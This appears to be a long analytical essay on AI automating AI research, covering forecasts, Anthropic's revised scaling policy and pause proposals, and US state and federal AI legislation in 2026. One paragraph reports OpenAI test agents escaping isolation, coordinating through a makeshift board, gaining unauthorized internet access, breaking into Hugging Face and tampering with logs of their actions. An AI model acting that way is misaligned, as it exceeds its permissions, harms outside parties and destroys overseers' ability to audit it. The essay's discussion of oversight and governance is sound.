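In 2025, Field and colleagues interviewed 25 researchers for 40 to 60 minutes each. They asked how AI might automate AI research, what companies would do with such systems and what governments should do about the risks. Eleven of the researchers worked or had worked at leading AI companies, and nine were academics.

Seventeen researchers described a similar path, in which AI systems would first speed up programmers, then handle parts of a project under human direction, and finally run whole research projects. Of the 20 who gave a clear opinion on release, half expected companies to keep systems capable of AI research for their own use, a fifth expected a public release, and the rest thought it would depend on the company or the government. Those who expected secrecy argued mainly that a release would help competitors and use up scarce computing power. Those who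 expected a release pointed to investors who want to see revenue. Almost all the researchers favoured more transparency, but they were split over whether governments should set limits that trigger a strong response if a company crosses them.

The interviews took place before AI systems wrote most of the code at these companies, so some of the doubts may be out of date. Field and colleagues used Claude to sort the researchers' positions into categories, which may have introduced errors.

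Forecasts have remained far apart since then. In May 2026, Jack Clark of Anthropic gave a 60% chance that an AI system able to build its own successor would exist by the end of 2028. Ege Erdil, who has co-written work on measuring the returns to research, was more doubtful in a November 2026 debate on Dwarkesh Patel's podcast, *AI researchers debate what we should do next*. Erdil gave about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029, then about two years away, and a median date of 2040 for full automation. The two forecasts are compatible, since a system could build its successor without setting off an explosion.

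### What would settle the question

The largest gaps are in information that AI companies have or could collect.

| Unanswered question | Data that would help |
|---|---|
| How fast is efficiency improving? | The computing power used to train each model since 2024 |
| How high are the returns to research effort? | Yearly spending on staff, on experiments and on running AI researchers |
| Can thinking replace experiments? | Trials that give research teams different amounts of computing power at random |
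| How much do AI systems contribute? | The share of technical advances that they produce, and controlled trials of how much they speed up research |
| How short can a round become? | The generation time for each stage of training |

There are no public figures on what companies spend to run AI systems as researchers, although these systems are the workforce the feedback loop is supposed to enlarge. Full-scale randomised trials would be expensive, so Cunningham and colleagues suggest instead asking research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the staff, twice the computing power, or both.

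*An apple picking model for AI R&D* describes a problem with relying on experiments. Any experiment in the next year or two will probably use AI systems that still need people for part of the work. What these systems contribute will run into diminishing returns, even if the contribution of a later system that could do everything would not. A disappointing result would therefore be weak evidence against an explosion. An encouraging result would also be hard to interpret, because small differences near the threshold determine whether progress fades or accelerates, and current measurements are too rough to detect them.

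## Companies and governments respond, 2026

While researchers disagreed about whether the feedback loop would run away, AI companies had to decide what to do if it did. Anthropic had already published a Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, which grouped safeguards into numbered AI Safety Levels and matched each level to a model's capabilities. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis from the Centre for the Governance of AI, the company committed to pausing development and deployment if it could not put the next level's safeguards in place in time.

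### Anthropic drops its promise to pause

On 24 February 2026 Anthropic replaced the policy with a third version that no longer contains this promise. Anthropic (2026) explained that its thresholds had turned out to be ambiguous. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but passing those tests did not show that the risk was high. The company supported a long laboratory trial to find out more, but the results were still unclear, and more powerful models are available by the time such studies finish.

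Anthropic had also hoped that governments would act once models crossed the thresholds, but American politics had turned towards competitiveness and growth. And a single company might be unable to provide the strictest safeguards. Anthropic cites a RAND report that calls the level of security needed to protect models from theft by the most capable states "currently not possible".

Anthropic's main justification in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is that the danger depends on what every developer does. If one company paused while the rest went on, the least careful developers would set the pace, and the one that paused could no longer do safety research on leading models. Fortune (2026) quotes Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, as saying that stopping alone "wouldn't actually help anyone". Anthropic concedes that this situation had not yet arisen when it changed the policy.

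The argument is partly reasonable, but Anthropic already had competitors in 2023, and a promise to pause is only useful if it holds when pausing would hurt the company. According to Semafor, a board member defended the new flexibility as better than "tying [ourselves] to the mast", but the phrase refers to Ulysses, who asked his crew to tie him there because he knew he would later want to get free.

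Anthropic still promises to delay in two situations. If it has a clear lead, it will delay until it can make a strong argument that it has contained the catastrophic risk, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. If all its close competitors can make such an argument, it will delay until its own precautions are at least as good as theirs. A company six months ahead would wait about six months at most. Neither promise applies in a close race with even one careless competitor, which is when people would most want somebody to stop.

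The policy also sets a threshold for AI R&D automation, which a model reaches if it could compress two years of AI progress, at the average pace of 2018 to 2024, into one. For such models Anthropic plans to log all critical development work, use AI to search the logs for threats and suspicious behaviour, and publish a risk report that at least one outside expert has reviewed. It recommends much more for the industry as a whole, including that developers should be able to show that not even their own chief executives could use the models to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic does not promise to meet that standard alone. Its policy page lists three more versions of the policy by the end of May.

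In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reports that many outsiders who follow the company closely think it broke its commitments. He asks why anyone else should make such a commitment if Anthropic can't. This worry is more serious because Anthropic says its first policy encouraged OpenAI and Google DeepMind to adopt similar ones within months, and a retreat could influence other companies just as much. In July, Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) described a wider retreat, though that does not show that Anthropic caused it.

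The criticism peaked on 18 November, the day before Anthropic first sold shares to the public. The sale raised more than $81 billion and valued the company at $1.5 trillion, according to Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #86*. The Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, organised *The MisAnthropic Statement*, whose signatories say that Anthropic warns about recursively self-improving AI "yet races to build it first". They accuse the company of quietly weakening its safety pledges and lobbying for self-serving regulation, and conclude that it "is not a safe AI company". The center also objects that Anthropic presents recursive self-improvement to investors as a core advantage (Constantin, 2026, *‘Not a safe AI company’*).

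The statement's word "quietly" is unfair to the February decision, which Anthropic announced and explained in public. Its charge that Anthropic's conduct doesn't match its warnings is stronger. More than 1,000 people had signed the statement by 24 November, including Nate Soares of MIRI, Guillaume Verdon, who wants AI built as fast as possible, and Steven Pinker, who had trusted the safety culture of advanced societies to deal with the risks. People with such different views can agree that a company doesn't act on its warnings without agreeing that the warnings are true. The statement is therefore evidence of distrust, but only weak evidence of how likely an intelligence explosion is.

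It also doesn't say what Anthropic should do instead. Soares comes closer in *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals* (2026). He is unsure whether it is ever right to build a technology that threatens everyone on the grounds that one can build it more safely than a competitor. But he is confident that anyone who does so takes on a greater duty to do everything possible to change the circumstances that force the choice.

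### A slowdown that waits for the others

On 4 June, Anthropic had proposed a way to change the circumstances. Its *When AI builds itself*, by Marina Favaro and Jack Clark, describes three possible futures. Progress may stall, which they think is unlikely. AI systems may do most of the work of AI development while people choose its direction, the outcome they think the evidence points to. Or AI systems may design their own successors, in which case the rare faults of today's models could compound from one generation to the next until people lose control.

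Favaro and Clark want the world to be able to slow or temporarily pause the most advanced AI development, so that institutions and alignment research can catch up. Several well-funded laboratories in several countries would have to stop under the same conditions, and each would need a way to check that the others had stopped. Anthropic "expects" that it would slow down or pause if such checks existed and the other leading developers verifiably did the same. It promised to research the checks and to bring companies, officials and researchers together to discuss them.

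They write that a credible pause has to specify what triggers it, what lifts it and who adjudicates, but they leave all three open. The threshold in the February policy, a doubling of the pace of progress, might serve as a trigger. It reflects Anthropic's definition of a "highly capable" model, the kind to which the company's own promises to delay apply. But it would be hard to apply across companies, since a firm could deny for months that its pace had doubled.

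Verification is the main obstacle. A training run is much easier to hide than a missile silo, and it runs on computers that have many innocent uses. Treaties on nuclear missiles took decades of work on inspections and trust, and Favaro and Clark think there won't be that much time with AI. Their proposal therefore depends on a safeguard that takes a long time to build, the kind described in the argument for early preparation.

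Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares the companies' position to a prisoner's dilemma, in which each company does best by continuing whatever the others do. In that situation, inspections are useless without penalties. But Anthropic says it would stop if the others did. If every company would do the same, proof that the others had stopped might be enough. However, Favaro and Clark call the incentive to secretly continue "enormous", since whoever continued could take the lead. An agreement would then also need penalties, which only governments could impose on companies in different countries.

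Many readers suspected Anthropic's motives. Futurism pointed out that a halt would cement Anthropic's dominance, and Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026) noted that the company had reportedly filed for its share sale only days before. But a proposal can be right even if it suits the company making it, and ControlAI's *Anthropic did not call for a pause on AI* makes the more useful objection that such statements do not bind companies to change course. Anthropic gives up nothing by making its offer until somebody builds the checks.

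The critic Gary Marcus, quoted by Futurism, called the paper a "bait and switch" because, he said, it had shown only faster coding under human control. He is right that most of Anthropic's figures concern coding. They do not show that AI can choose research directions, which Favaro and Clark admit is still a human advantage. But a verification system takes years to build, so work on it has to start before anyone can show that AI has that ability.

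### The summer's incidents and the calls to slow down

In July, OpenAI reported that its AI agents had escaped a test. According to Chan and colleagues, the company had assigned about 1,200 agents to hacking exercises, each agent supposedly isolated from the rest. The agents coordinated through a makeshift message board, gained internet access without permission, broke into the AI company Hugging Face to obtain private information and tried to tamper with records of their actions. The incident happened during internal testing, before any product review could have caught it, though it was not an intelligence explosion.

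On 28 July, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies, including senior executives, published the statement "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development" (quoted in MLex, *Frontier US AI employees call for 'pacing' of development*, 2026). They wanted the tools ready in case a slowdown became necessary but did not ask for an immediate one, according to *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026).

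Anthropic's chief executive went further in September, writing in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that "we must slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models". He argued that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer and that work on preventing risks needed time to keep up. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk responded favourably. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), Dave Karpf accepts that a commercial race makes the risks worse but asks why the industry should police itself when Amodei's company is winning the race.

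### The three priorities of Chan and colleagues

On 28 September a group of 22 researchers published *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* They argue that the evidence makes an explosion plausible enough for governments to prepare urgently, though they do not predict one. The group includes Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI, Jack Clark of Anthropic, Eric Horvitz of Microsoft, Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. Horvitz co-chaired the AAAI panel that in 2009 reported "overall skepticism" about an intelligence explosion. That report summarised many people's opinions, so it does not show how far his own view has changed.

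Their first priority is visibility. Companies would report how they divide research spending between people, experiments and AI systems that do research, how much those systems contribute, and how quickly efficiency improves. They would also report incidents and explain how they decide to give AI systems a larger role in research. Chan and colleagues suggest that independent evaluators might test systems before a company uses them internally, or that auditors might work inside the company, much as the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission stations inspectors at power plants.

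Steering comes next. Chan and colleagues propose that governments consider:

- a speed limit on how much capabilities may grow within a given period;
- safety conditions that a company must meet before it continues;
- a way for data centres to shut down particular AI research jobs;
- isolated computer networks for the riskiest work, so that AI systems cannot escape or send anything out;
- methods for verifying international agreements, and war games to rehearse a crisis.

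Prizes, tax incentives and grants of computing power could direct research towards alignment or neglected diseases. Countries should also make clear in advance whether and how they would deter a rival from scaling up automated AI research, to avoid unintended escalation. Reports that a rival is close to an intelligence explosion help governments prepare, but they might also alarm a country into attacking sooner.

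The third priority is adaptation, or making society better able to cope. AI can speed up the design of viruses and vaccines, but a virus spreads by itself, while a vaccine has to be manufactured and given to one person at a time. Defences that depend on physical work therefore need a head start. Chan and colleagues also want officials to learn to use AI safely, courts and legislatures to have AI tools for checking the executive, and citizens to have access to systems that help them document and contest unlawful uses of AI. They would require the government's own AI systems to follow the law.

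They argue that an explosion would outpace normal policymaking, so governments should prepare measures "in advance" and activate them as evidence of benefits and risks comes in. For example, legislators could decide now who would enforce a speed limit, how to measure speed and how a company could appeal, without yet putting the limit into effect. This is a good answer to much of the evidence dilemma, because passing a dormant rule is far less burdensome than obeying an active one.

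It is still undecided what evidence should trigger the measures. Chan and colleagues list indicators that an explosion has begun but don't say what level of each should prompt action. MacAskill and Moorhouse had suggested acting when AI does half the labour of machine-learning researchers. Anthropic's estimate for its own research and development had already reached 26% by August, so governments may not have long to agree on a threshold.

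Chan and colleagues acknowledge that their proposals could do harm. A badly designed mechanism might let a government slow research at every company except a favoured one, and slower progress would delay the benefits of AI. Stricter rules should apply mainly to companies with the most capable research systems, but choosing the threshold involves trade-offs. Chan and colleagues give no detailed protection against favouritism. A published rule that applied to every company above the threshold would at least leave officials less discretion than the power to halt one company at a time.

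### What the state laws require

By December 2026 three American states had passed laws on the most advanced AI. California's SB 53, in force since January, requires large developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and to report critical safety incidents within 15 days. It also protects whistleblowers. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and applies to large developers with annual revenue above $500 million. They too must publish safety frameworks, but they must report critical incidents within 72 hours, and a first violation can cost up to $1 million, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026).

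Illinois's SB 315 also takes effect at the start of 2027. The law firm Morrison Foerster explains in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) that it is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large developers. The audits begin in 2028.

The laws only partly cover AI used inside companies. SB 53 requires large developers to send the state summaries of any assessments they conduct of catastrophic risk from internal use. But Chan and colleagues find that existing reporting rules either cover internal AI research inadequately or do not specify which indicators companies must report. A developer could apparently obey the law without telling anyone what share of its research is done by AI, the most useful figure for detecting an intelligence explosion.

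The main sponsors of the state laws seem to regard them as a beginning. In *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (2026), published on 3 September, they called that summer's reports of AI agents cheating on tests and hacking real companies "a warning shot to us all".

### What Congress is considering

Federal law has moved more slowly. Eleven AI bills left committee over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026). In *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday*, Stanciuc (2026) found three more proposals in the Senate, including a ban on superintelligence from Senator Bernie Sanders, but no timetable for a vote on any of them.

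*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the three most serious regulatory proposals as of 4 December. All would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws. They differ in how much else they would require. The description of the ban below comes from *Reason* magazine, which argues that the ban would criminalise today's AI.

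| Proposal | What distinguishes it | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (Rep. Lori Trahan) | Sets no binding federal safety standards | Revised bill, not law |
| MONITOR Act (Sen. Adam Schiff) | Requires approval before a developer releases an advanced model | Bill, not law |
| SAFE AI Act (Reps. Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy) | Puts government evaluators inside companies, makes developers liable for unintended harm to third parties and allows limits on how fast capabilities grow | Discussion draft |
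| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act (Sen. Bernie Sanders and Rep. Greg Casar) | Outlaws superintelligent AI and systems with listed "precursor" traits, and pauses advanced development | Bill, not law |

The SAFE AI draft comes closest to what Chan and colleagues want, because evaluators inside a company could see research that never leads to a public release. Approval at release, as in the MONITOR Act, comes late for this purpose because a company may already have spent months using the model to build its successor.

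Most of the measures in the SAFE AI draft would start 18 months after it passed, so if Congress passed it in January 2027, they would begin in about July 2028. Chan and colleagues mention tentative extrapolations in which AI systems can complete months-long research projects by mid-2028, and Lifland and colleagues expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027. On either forecast, the regulator would have little or no time to practise before such systems arrived.

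The White House has acted without a new law. Hashim and colleagues write that a White House body called the SI Force has given leading developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors. They also write that the MONITOR Act would in effect formalise the Trump administration's existing approach to releases. Acting without Congress is faster, but a later administration can reverse the policy just as quickly.

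In October, *Politico* published a draft federal bill that Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers. In *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, Hashim (2026) judged it much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and thought it might make a dangerous release harder to prevent than it already was. Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, replied that the draft did not include everything the company wanted and that it was still working out whether Amodei's ideas on pacing could become law. Mowshowitz (2026) quotes Cimino in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, and objects that a company circulating a bill is showing lawmakers what it is asking for. In November, Amodei (2026) published *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, which proposes principles for legislation and lists voluntary steps.

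### The case against slowing down

Amodei himself explains that a slowdown could delay cures. He believes AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years, and his father died of a disease that became curable only a few years later. Anyone who shares that hope has to count the deaths during a delay, as Bostrom did. This is a serious objection to a long pause, or to one that starts too early to be useful, but it hardly applies to reporting rules, audits or a speed limit that is not yet in force. Amodei thinks that even a slower pace "will still seem fast".

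Rivalry with China makes an American slowdown harder to defend. Chan and colleagues cite an estimate from May 2026 that open models, which anyone can download, trail the best closed ones by four months. Many of the strongest open models are Chinese. If the estimate is right, American companies that stopped alone for much longer than that could lose their lead, though rivals who learn from the leaders' work might slow down too. Favaro and Clark accept that a slowdown which only helps the least cautious developers catch up "could leave everyone less safe". That risk is a reason to work with China on verification before a crisis. The suspicion at Fudan University suggests this will be hard, because Chinese readers can see an American call for restraint as a way to protect an American lead.

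People who fear emergency powers can point to a recent case. In June the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to deny all foreign nationals access to its two newest models, citing what the Council on Foreign Relations described as unspecified national security concerns. Outsiders could not judge whether the order was justified, though that does not prove it was an abuse. A government that can halt AI research on similar grounds could use the power to punish a company or reward its competitor. Leaving these decisions to industry has a similar drawback. Mistral, a French developer of open models, told Axios that it is also a risk when a handful of companies decide "behind closed doors" what is safe for everyone else.

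These objections apply most strongly to powers to stop or slow research, and governments have done the least to prepare these powers. The measures already in force mostly require companies to publish information.

| Preparation called for | In force on 5 December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Published safety frameworks | California; New York and Illinois from January 2027 |
| Reports of serious incidents | California, within 15 days; New York from January 2027, within 72 hours |
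| Independent audits | Illinois from 2028; White House deadline of 31 December for hiring auditors |
| Standard reports on how much AI research AI systems do | No requirement; some companies publish figures voluntarily |
| Evaluators or auditors inside companies | No law; part of the SAFE AI draft |
| Legal power to block dangerous models | No federal statute; part of the FRONTIER, MONITOR and SAFE AI proposals |
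| A speed limit on capabilities | No law; part of the SAFE AI draft |
| A verified slowdown across companies and countries | No agreement; Anthropic has promised research on verification |
| A company's promise to pause | Anthropic, only if it has a clear lead or all its close competitors have strong safeguards |
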